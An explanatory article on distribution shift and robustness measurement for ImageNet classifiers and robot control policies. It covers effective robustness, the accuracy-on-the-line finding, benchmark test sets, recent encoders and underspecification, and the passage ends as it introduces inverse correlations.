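# In-distribution and out-of-distribution robustness in vision and control models: what ImageNet research implies for deployed policies

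## What robustness means and how it is measured

A machine learning model learns a task from examples, and its developers usually test it on other examples held back from the same collection. Robustness is how well the model still performs when the examples change, such as when they come from another camera or city, the weather is worse, or a chair is lying on its side. Researchers have measured this in great detail on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They test classifiers, which take an image and return a category. Robustness also matters for policies, which are learned controllers that map observations to actions, where a wrong output moves a robot arm or a car.

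### Training conditions and other conditions

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source and conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the source or conditions differ. The difference between training conditions and those of testing or use is called distribution shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that low error on ID data shows only that a model will do well on new samples from exactly the same distribution. But a kitchen robot has to work in homes its makers never saw, and software for satellite images has to work on next year's images.

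One common cause of failure under distribution shift is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the standard example of a classifier that has learned to identify cows by the grass around them. It does very well on images of cows on grass but fails when the cow is on a beach.

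Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone made it by altering existing ones. Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Their synthetic shifts include noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial examples (tiny pixel changes computed to make a classifier err). The equivalent in robotics is changing the lighting or the table texture in a simulator. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control precisely, since a researcher can apply them to any image at any strength. Nobody can specify exactly what changed in a natural shift, and the same is true of the shifts that occur after a model is deployed.

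A classifier's score might drop under a natural shift only because the new test set has bad labels or impossible images. To guard against this, Taori and colleagues used natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. They also cite an experiment in which people scored about as well on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so the drop that classifiers show between those two sets is due to the classifiers themselves.

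### From classifiers to policies

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a modern robot policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where the observation oₜ contains camera images, a language instruction and the robot's readings of its own body, and Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions. Developers train policies in two main ways. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, much as a classifier learns to copy labels. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, scores the results with a reward signal, and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Either kind of policy may process its camera images with a pre-trained visual representation, which is an image encoder trained on other data.

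A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web. Developers fine-tune this network to take images and an instruction as input and output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) restricts the term to systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose among predefined skills.

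For policies, the usual equivalent of accuracy is success rate, the share of attempts in which the policy completes its task. Like accuracy, it can mislead. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A policy's actions also affect what its cameras record next, so one error can lead to others, which cannot happen when a classifier is tested on a fixed set of images.

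### Four questions under one word

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a usable claim of robustness must specify four things: a target (what should stay stable, such as accuracy in use), a modifier (what varies, such as the source of the images), a domain (which variations count) and a tolerance (how much change in the target is acceptable). The target is robust if no variation in the domain changes it by more than the tolerance. For example, if the model is a classifier that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images, which is their running example, a hospital can check the claim that its accuracy falls by at most two points on images from five other specified machines.

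Papers on image models and robots often leave some of the slots empty, and they use the word for answers to at least four different questions:

- How high is the score on the shifted test set? This is the shifted accuracy.
- How much lower is it than the ID score of the same model? This is the robustness gap.
- Does the model do better under shift than its ID accuracy would lead one to expect? This is effective robustness.
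- Will it cope with novel conditions, meaning conditions of use that no one listed or tested in advance?

Taori and colleagues use a small example to distinguish the first of these from the others. Model A scores 0.80 on the standard test set and 0.75 on the shifted one, while model B scores 0.90 and 0.76. B is the better choice for the shifted conditions because it is right slightly more often there (and much more often under the old conditions). But Taori and colleagues would still call A more robust, because it loses only 5 points to the shift and B loses 14.

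Both judgements are sound, but they concern different properties. Problems arise when a paper defines robustness one way and measures it another. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), for instance, calls a model robust if it performs consistently in and out of distribution, which concerns the gap between the two, but then measures how far models rise above a trend line, which concerns effective robustness. A model can be well above the trend line and still have a wide gap.

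### Effective robustness

Shifted accuracy has a confounder. Models that score higher on ID data tend to score higher on OOD data as well, so a new training method may raise the shifted score simply by producing a better model all round. Taori and colleagues wanted to know what remains after subtracting that effect. They write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one, and define effective robustness as

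ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The baseline β(x) is the accuracy expected under distribution shift from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues measured both accuracies for 78 standard models, which were trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and not designed specifically for robustness. They then rescaled the accuracies and fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy under shift from standard accuracy. Effective robustness, ρ, is zero for a model on this line and positive for a model above it.

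The rescaling matters because accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, and a straight line through raw accuracies sooner or later leaves that range. Taori and colleagues use the logit,

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer and runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. It stretches the scale near the ends. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 on the logit scale; going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, which fits the intuition that halving the last errors is a large step. Miller and colleagues use the probit instead, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which has a similar shape. The reason for choosing either is partly empirical: on these scales the points fall much closer to a line. That many models do fall on one line after rescaling is the finding known as accuracy on the line.

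Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline out in full as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line and expit undoes the logit. So the fit happens on the stretched scale, but ρ itself is a plain difference between two accuracies.

Calculating the effective robustness of models A and B requires a baseline, which the example does not yet include. Suppose the slope w is 1, so that the shift divides every ordinary model's odds of a right answer by the same constant. Model A has odds of 4 to 1 on the standard test set, and model B has odds of 9 to 1. The table gives ρ for three invented baselines.

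| Baseline: the shift divides the odds by | Expected of A | ρ(A) | Expected of B | ρ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.762 | −0.012 | 0.878 | −0.118 |
| 2 | 0.667 | +0.083 | 0.818 | −0.058 |
| 3 | 0.571 | +0.179 | 0.750 | +0.010 |

The four accuracies are the same in every row, but both models score below the baseline under the mildest shift and above it under the harshest. Relative to the baseline, A does better than B in every row. B would overtake A only if the baseline rose by less than one point between standard accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90, because B scores only one point higher than A on the shifted test set.

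EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a Google classifier trained with 300 million extra images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the baseline predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, which would nearly halve the model's odds of classifying an image correctly. The actual drop is 7.5 points, so ρ is about 1.1 points. This is a good result by the standards of the survey that reports it, but the model still loses most of the accuracy that the baseline predicts it would lose.

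The baseline also depends on choices that cannot be seen from ρ alone. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits the line to the average accuracy over several shifted test sets, so a model can gain on one shift and lose on another without any change in its score. The choice of ID test set can distort comparisons more. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test for both. With ImageNet as the ID test, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and so looked more robust. With a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models looked more robust. Each group looked better when the ID test set came from the other group's training distribution, because its ID accuracy was lower there and the baseline therefore predicted lower accuracy under shift.

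Applying the measure to robots is also difficult in practice. A baseline for a manipulation task would need many ordinary policies, each run many times in both conditions, and physical trials cost far more than running photographs through a network.

### Relative robustness

Effective robustness can reward a change that makes a model worse. If a training method lowers both accuracies, but lowers the standard one by enough, the model ends up above the line with fewer right answers everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity. For a model f and a version f′ of it with some intervention applied, relative robustness is

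τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

the plain change in shifted accuracy. They ask that a useful intervention make both ρ and τ positive.

In practice, ρ and τ can have opposite signs. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier on images altered to mislead it, gave an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test of whether a classifier stays right across neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. For ResNet-50 models, however, the average τ on that test was −8.5 points, meaning that adversarial training made them less accurate on the video frames on average. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) also required gains on both measures, for models with few training images, and found that interventions often failed to achieve both at once.

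τ can also be positive while ρ falls. Suppose B were the result of an intervention on A. Standard accuracy would rise by ten points and shifted accuracy by only one, so τ would be +0.01. The baseline that halves the odds predicts a rise of about 15 points in shifted accuracy, so ρ would fall from +0.083 to −0.058.

### The same name for a ratio

Recent work does not always use the same formula for "effective robustness", so readers need to check which one a paper uses. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, the fraction of ID accuracy that a model keeps under the shift, and acknowledges that this conflicts with the term's other meaning. The ratio needs no baseline, but it does not remove the advantage of a high ID score. For example, a model that goes from 0.90 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.89 and one that goes from 0.80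 to 0.70 has a ratio of 0.88, so the ratio ranks the more accurate model higher. Under the halving baseline, their values of ρ are −0.018 and +0.033, which reverses the ranking.

Ponnock's data show such a reversal. The study trained small image models to copy a teacher network's attention maps, which record the parts of an image that the network uses. Across fifteen runs, the ratio rose almost in step with the length of training (a correlation of 0.978). When robustness was recomputed as a residual above a fitted line, its correlation with training length was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models were used to fit the line. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also changed sign for two of three random seeds under every baseline tried. Ponnock made this check after the fact, and 24 models within a narrow band of ID accuracy provide weak support for a baseline. The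 paper's main comparisons are between models of nearly equal ID accuracy, where the two definitions give the same order, but outside that case the ratio and ρ rank models on different properties.

The same care applies to other ratios, such as the score in *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests models that forecast the movement of road traffic. The score is a reference model's error divided by the tested model's error. A score above 1 means the tested model did better than the reference, and changing the reference changes the score.

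### Conditions nobody listed

Shifted accuracy, the gap and ρ all require a shifted test set, so they cover only shifts that someone has already thought of. Taori and colleagues expect that their tests miss some shifts, which would remain a concern even if models solved all the ones they defined. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, a claim about novel conditions does not specify its domain, and they observe that an unspecified range of situations is hard to turn into a test.

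Hornischer shows that a simple version of the demand for stability everywhere is too strong. In this version, a classification is robust if it stays the same on every image within some fixed small distance, and a classifier may label an image "2" only if that label is robust. If a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the next, leads from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 7, then a classifier that labels the first image "2" must give the same label to every image in the chain, including the 7. The only classifiers that meet the requirement label every image "2" or none.

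The weak point is the assumption about the chain. Hornischer's main theorem doesn't need it, but makes further assumptions about which behaviour deserves trust. Hornischer takes the result as a reason to revise the notion of robustness, and sees a probabilistic version as a promising start. The simple case already shows that testing can't guarantee robustness on every input, because any classifier that draws a distinction has borderline inputs. A guarantee therefore has to specify which inputs it covers or what failure rate it allows.

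## Surveys of existing ImageNet models

A simple way to study distribution shift is to collect classifiers that other people have trained and score them all on the same test sets. Such a survey can cover hundreds of models, because running a trained model on photographs takes little compute. Its weakness is that the researchers don't control how the models were made, so two that differ in robustness usually also differ in size, training data and training method.

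### ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build a new test set with no distribution shift from the original. Researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and some of the reported progress might have been specific to those images. So Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online tasks) to pick out the ones that showed a given category. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 new images.

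Recht and colleagues tested existing classifiers on a new ImageNet test set, and every one scored lower than on the original, mostly by 11 to 14 points. The most accurate fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. They equate the loss with about five years of progress in the field.

Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images an accuracy is uncertain by only about one point. Overtuning to the old images is also unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, later models, which had gone through more rounds of tuning, would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact they gained slightly more. Across the models,

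new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. Tuning that inflated every model's old score by the same amount would not show up in the slope, and Recht and colleagues could not rule that out. But their leading explanation is that the new images are a little harder.

Accuracy on ImageNetV2 depended heavily on how the images were selected. For each image, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category. In the main version, they matched these shares as closely as they could to those of the original ImageNet images. They also built a version from images that at least 70% of workers had picked, where average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the ImageNet level, and one from the most frequently picked images, where it was 2.1 points above. The team reviewed all three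 versions by hand to remove wrong labels, so choosing differently among correctly labelled photographs from one website changed average accuracy by 14 points. This is about the same as the range across all the convolutional networks since AlexNet that they tested. On each version, the models' accuracy still rose linearly with their accuracy on ImageNet.

This makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Engstrom and others that the true drop is less than 3.6 points, which would mean that most of the measured drop comes from how the images were chosen.

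People, however, score almost the same on both sets. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people label 1,000 images from each set, after weeks of practice on other ImageNet images. About a fifth of the images have more than one correct label, so any correct label counted. On this more lenient score, each person's results on the two sets were within one percentage point of each other, while ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and a model trained on a billion Instagram images fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

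The five people tested also co-wrote the paper, and three of them had seen the test images about six months earlier, but the two who had not show the same pattern. With 1,000 images per set, each score is uncertain by one to two points, much less than the models' losses of five to eight. So whatever makes the new images harder for classifiers does not make them noticeably harder for trained people.

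### Test sets designed to be hard

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to remove clues that ordinary photographs contain, such as a chair standing upright in a typical room. They asked almost 6,000 workers to photograph objects at home, randomly assigning each picture one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. After checks, they kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. ObjectNet therefore represents a change of pose, viewpoint and background, but it is otherwise easy because most objects are centred and in full view.

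Six ImageNet classifiers lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy varied by about 15 points with the room, 20 with the rotation and 15 with the camera angle, and choosing only the favourable conditions brought it most of the way back to the ImageNet level. This analysis probably overstates the effect of the conditions somewhat, because Barbu and colleagues ranked them by accuracy within each category before averaging. With about 160 images per category, some conditions will rank highest by chance. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects. Taori and colleagues add that a re-examination of ObjectNet found problems with its labels but still found a substantial drop after allowing for them.

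Retraining helped less than Barbu and colleagues expected. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on ObjectNet images, starting from 29% accuracy on the shared categories. Accuracy rose to 39% with 8 images per category, 45% with 16, and only 50% with 64. On other datasets, 8 images per category typically add about 37 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs that a classifier gets wrong. They downloaded images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on them. They discarded an image if either classifier labelled it correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence, then picked clear examples by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier filtering and 80 ended up in the set. The final 7,500 images cover 200 categories. DenseNet-121, which was not used for filtering, got about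 2% of them right, while ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on normal ImageNet images of the same categories. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%.

A low score on such a set partly reflects how its images were filtered. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A.

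ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions such as drawings and paintings, which workers on the original ImageNet were instructed to avoid. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), its 30,000 images of 200 categories came from Flickr searches for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", and workers confirmed the results. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches. Both datasets change the medium, and both count as natural shifts because nobody altered the images for the test. ImageNet-C is synthetic. It applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts, to the original test images, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

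### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, 38 kinds of image corruption, restyled images and adversarial attacks. The models included 78 standard models that set the baseline for effective robustness (ρ), 86 with some feature meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet provides.

Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The line fitted to the standard models had an r² (the share of the variation it explains) of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Most features meant to increase robustness left models on or near the line. Some raised shifted accuracy, but usually by no more than the rise in standard accuracy would predict.

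This high r² needs careful interpretation because the models range from AlexNet to the best of 2020. A line through such a wide range can fit almost perfectly without predicting much about differences among the few top models, which are the ones anybody would choose between. In Recht and colleagues' data, for instance, the model that ranked fourth on ImageNet came first on ImageNetV2, and the one that ranked first came third, although their accuracies on the new images were the same to one decimal place. The line is a good guide to whether a much better classifier will also be better under these shifts, but not to which of two nearly equal classifiers will be.

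The main exception to the pattern was training on larger and more diverse data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images had a ρ of 1.5 points. These gains are small for so much data, and more data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on Google's collection of 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23 points.

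Taori and colleagues also tested whether synthetic tests could replace natural ones. Among models outside the standard group, ρ on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. These correlations may be weak partly because the best values of ρ on ImageNetV2 are only one or two percentage points, and each accuracy is uncertain by about one point. But the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Robustness to some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than robustness to others, but models trained on brightness changes were not noticeably more robust to a change of dataset.

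Results differed on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as artwork instead of photographs. A model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that transform the training images, had a ρ of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model had a ρ of 22.7 and also gained 5.7 points of plain accuracy on the renditions. Extra data still gave the largest ρ, 29.1. So synthetic training changes can help with a natural shift, at least from photographs to artwork. Taori and colleagues' finding of "little to no transfer" is based mostly on shifts from one set of photographs to another.

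### Neighbouring video frames

A camera-based policy receives a stream of frames, and a classifier that is right on one frame can be wrong on the next. Two of the test sets in the survey, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, measure this. Each item is a video frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to people. The standard score is accuracy on the central frame. The shifted score counts an item as correct only if the classifier is right on every frame.

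Adversarially trained models had higher worst-frame accuracy here than their central-frame accuracy predicted. As shown in the previous section's example, their average ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 6.7 points, while their average relative robustness (τ) was −8.5 for ResNet-50 models. On YTBB-Robust the averages were 4.9 and −0.7. These models lose less accuracy between the central frame and the worst one, but they start lower, and on ImageNet-Vid-Robust they also end lower. Models without adversarial training reach the highest worst-frame accuracy there.

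Robustness to small computed pixel changes partly carried over to video, which makes sense because consecutive frames also differ in small ways. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. If a machine acts on each frame separately, one bad frame can cause a mistake, so worst-frame accuracy matters, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were worse by that measure. A system that combines several frames before acting can tolerate an occasional error, but the test does not measure this tolerance. Among the models trained on more data, only EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with a substantial ρ, 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. These video sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images respectively.

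### The same pattern outside ImageNet

The shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 was unintended and mild, and a straight line might not appear under larger shifts. Miller and colleagues looked for lines in several kinds of task, using more than 3,000 trained models. Much of their evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten categories. The table gives a selection of their fits on the probit scale.

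| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | repeat of the collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | same categories, images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
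| Rendered household objects | changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The household-object task, estimating an object's pose, is the closest to robotics because a robot arm needs the pose to grasp the object. But the images are computer renderings and the shift is synthetic. The wildlife fit is much looser than the others. For models trained from scratch, the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and pre-trained models follow a different line. Miller and colleagues also report shifts with no usable line, such as the shift to tissue slides from a new hospital.

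Where models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall on a line, few changes to the models or their training move them off it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found that neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, fell on the same line. They also varied model size, regularisation and optimiser, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the images. Each change moved models along the line, with an R² of 0.99 each time. They found the same result on four other shifts, including the satellite images and the household objects.

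ImageNet was not among those four, but Taori and colleagues had already done part of the work on it. They trained models on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the ImageNet images, and separately on 500, 250 and 125 of the categories. These changes affected accuracy but not ρ on ImageNetV2. A developer who trains longer or collects more images from the same source can expect better results under shifts of this kind, but should still expect the usual drop in accuracy.

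### Recent encoders on the old tests

The surveys of 2020 and 2021 describe classifiers that are now well out of date. Many current systems use a general image encoder trained on a very large collection of images. Researchers often test such an encoder by linear probing, which means freezing it and training only a linear classifier on top. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an encoder from Meta, gives these scores in percent for linear classifiers trained on ImageNet's training images. The ImageNet-C figure is an error score, so lower is better.

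| Encoder | Learns from | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch | C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | images | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 30.0 |
| PEcore | images and text | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 22.7 |
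| AIMv2 | images and text | 87.9 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | images and text | 87.9 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

Accuracy on deliberately hard test sets has risen greatly since 2020. On ImageNet-A, it rose from about 2% for DenseNet-121 to 89.0% for PEcore, close to estimated human accuracy. On ImageNet-R, the best model trained without extra data in Taori and colleagues' survey got 57.8%, while SigLIP 2 and PEcore both get 92.2%.

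The accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 has hardly changed. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent lost 7.5 points in 2020, and DINOv3, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, loses 7.0, which raises ρ from 1.1 to roughly 1.6. Five years of work have made less difference on this unintended shift than on the others, though the unusual way ImageNetV2's images were selected may account for some of the remaining drop.

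The line also explains less of the variation in accuracy on the harder test sets than it used to. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP have the same ImageNet accuracy and nearly the same ImageNetV2 accuracy, but differ by seven points on ImageNet-A. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.1 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 12.6. The six models have similar ImageNet accuracy, so that score alone doesn't show these differences.

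One reason for the large gains may be that these encoders were trained on similar pictures. SigLIP 2, for example, was trained on 10 billion web images, which very probably include cartoons and sketches. ImageNet-R is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on ImageNet photographs, but less clearly so for SigLIP 2, where only the linear classifier on top was limited to ImageNet.

Encoders that learn from images and text can also classify images zero-shot, by matching them to category names without any ImageNet training. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot accuracies of 85.0% on ImageNet, 79.8% on ImageNetV2 and 88.0% on ObjectNet for its largest model. One of the larger versions of CLIP, an influential predecessor from OpenAI, gets 75.5%, 69.0% and 69.9% on the same sets. ObjectNet shares only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the two tasks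 are not equally difficult, and SigLIP 2's higher score on ObjectNet does not mean that the shift helped.

Of the two ways of using SigLIP 2, the linear classifier scores about four points higher on ImageNet but about nine points lower on ObjectNet. The evaluations come from different papers and use different image resolutions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it looks as if fitting even a small classifier to ImageNet can reduce the encoder's robustness.

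### What the robust models have in common

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared more than 200 models to find what the robust ones have in common. It counted a model as robust if it reached at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy, on average, under natural shifts. Only CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC met both criteria. They shared four traits: a large network, long training, an objective of matching images with captions, and a training set of about 400 million examples or more. Feuer and colleagues suggest treating these traits as prerequisites for robustness.

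DINOv3 is a counterexample to the first. It learns from images without captions, yet it averages 81.9% over the five natural shifts in the table above, or 93% of its ImageNet accuracy. The comparison is approximate because the average depends on which test sets are included, but DINOv3 is above the threshold by some margin. With only three successes, any trait they happened to share would have looked necessary.

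The evidence about training data has the same problem. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent and the ResNet-101 with negative ρ both used Google's 300 million images. They differ in architecture and training method, and NoisyStudent also learns from labels that an earlier model produced, so the survey can't show which difference matters. Taori and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number of images alone is not the cause, but they covered only training sets smaller than ImageNet. Finding the cause requires training models that differ in only one respect.

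Another difficulty, which more surveys of the same kind would not solve, is that good results on one shift often fail to carry over to another. CLIP kept 94% of its accuracy on Feuer and colleagues' natural shifts and 68% on their synthetic ones, while NoisyStudent kept 81% and 82%. No model with synthetic results kept as much as 90% on those shifts. SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 are within half a point of each other on ObjectNet, but their error scores on ImageNet-C are 30.0 and 19.6 respectively. The ImageNet-C scores would help someone choose between them for a camera that will face rain and vibration, while the ObjectNet scores would help very little. No score exists for a condition that resembles none of the test sets, and it may not be obvious that the condition is new. Recht and colleagues copied the source, period and instructions of the original ImageNet as closely as they could, but still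 could not say what made the new photographs harder.

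## Re-analyses that find exceptions to the linear trend

ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy closely on most of the shifts in the surveys. A developer relying on that trend needs to know when it fails. Some exceptions were visible in the surveys, and others appeared only when researchers trained models differently or scored parts of a test set separately.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a dataset of small tissue images from breast cancer patients, and the task is to classify whether each image contains tumour. The OOD test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images and that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so a developer couldn't use ID accuracy to predict whether a model would work there.

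Averaging each model's results over ten training runs still left a wide range. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, narrowed the range considerably but didn't eliminate it.

Part of the spread in OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 may come from the test set. Images from one slide look alike, so a large test set may contain few independent examples. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by making several altered copies of each image in a small set. OOD accuracy then varied more between models, and the effect was much stronger when the near-copies were in the test set than in the training set. It is unclear whether this could produce a range as wide as Camelyon17's.

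Even a simple shift can break the linear trend. On CIFAR-10, simulated fog gives an almost perfect line, but plain random noise gives an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. These differences would be hard to predict by looking at the pictures.

### Models that differ only by random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) offer one explanation for such scatter. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out ID data but behave differently on other data.

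This differs from the usual explanation of spurious correlations, in which a shortcut helps on the training data and every good model learns it. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If such a shortcut were the cause, two models trained with the same procedure should fail in the same way. If they fail differently, the training data allowed more than one solution, and something arbitrary determined which one each model learned, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights.

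D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on a Google dataset of 300 million images, varying only the seed and the way they initialised the fine-tuning. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

| Model | ImageNet | Pixelated images | Changed contrast | ObjectNet |
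|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would typically be about half a percentage point apart on ImageNet and 11 points apart on pixelated images. ImageNet accuracy barely predicted which ones would do well on the corrupted images.

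This doesn't contradict the surveys, because their trend lines don't help in choosing between nearly equal models. On ObjectNet, the only natural shift in the table, the seed hardly affects average accuracy, but it does affect which images a model gets wrong. Two of the ResNets gave different answers on 25% of ImageNet images in the categories shared with ObjectNet, and on 51% of ObjectNet images. In some of these cases, both answers were wrong.

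The medical examples are closer to real use but smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random initialisation. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The difference was significant even after allowing for the small sample of 287 images from the new camera (p = 0.007). In a similar test, the scores of ten skin-condition classifiers varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for only one of the four skin types they checked (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

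A score on shifted data therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested. A developer who retrains with the same code and data should run the shifted tests again, even if the ID score hasn't changed.

### Inverse correlations and the choice of models

Underspecification produces scatter, but in a worse case, models that do better on ID data can do worse on OOD data. For example, if cows stand on grass and camels on sand in training, and the OOD test swaps the backgrounds, a model that relies more on the background will score higher on ID data and lower on OOD data.

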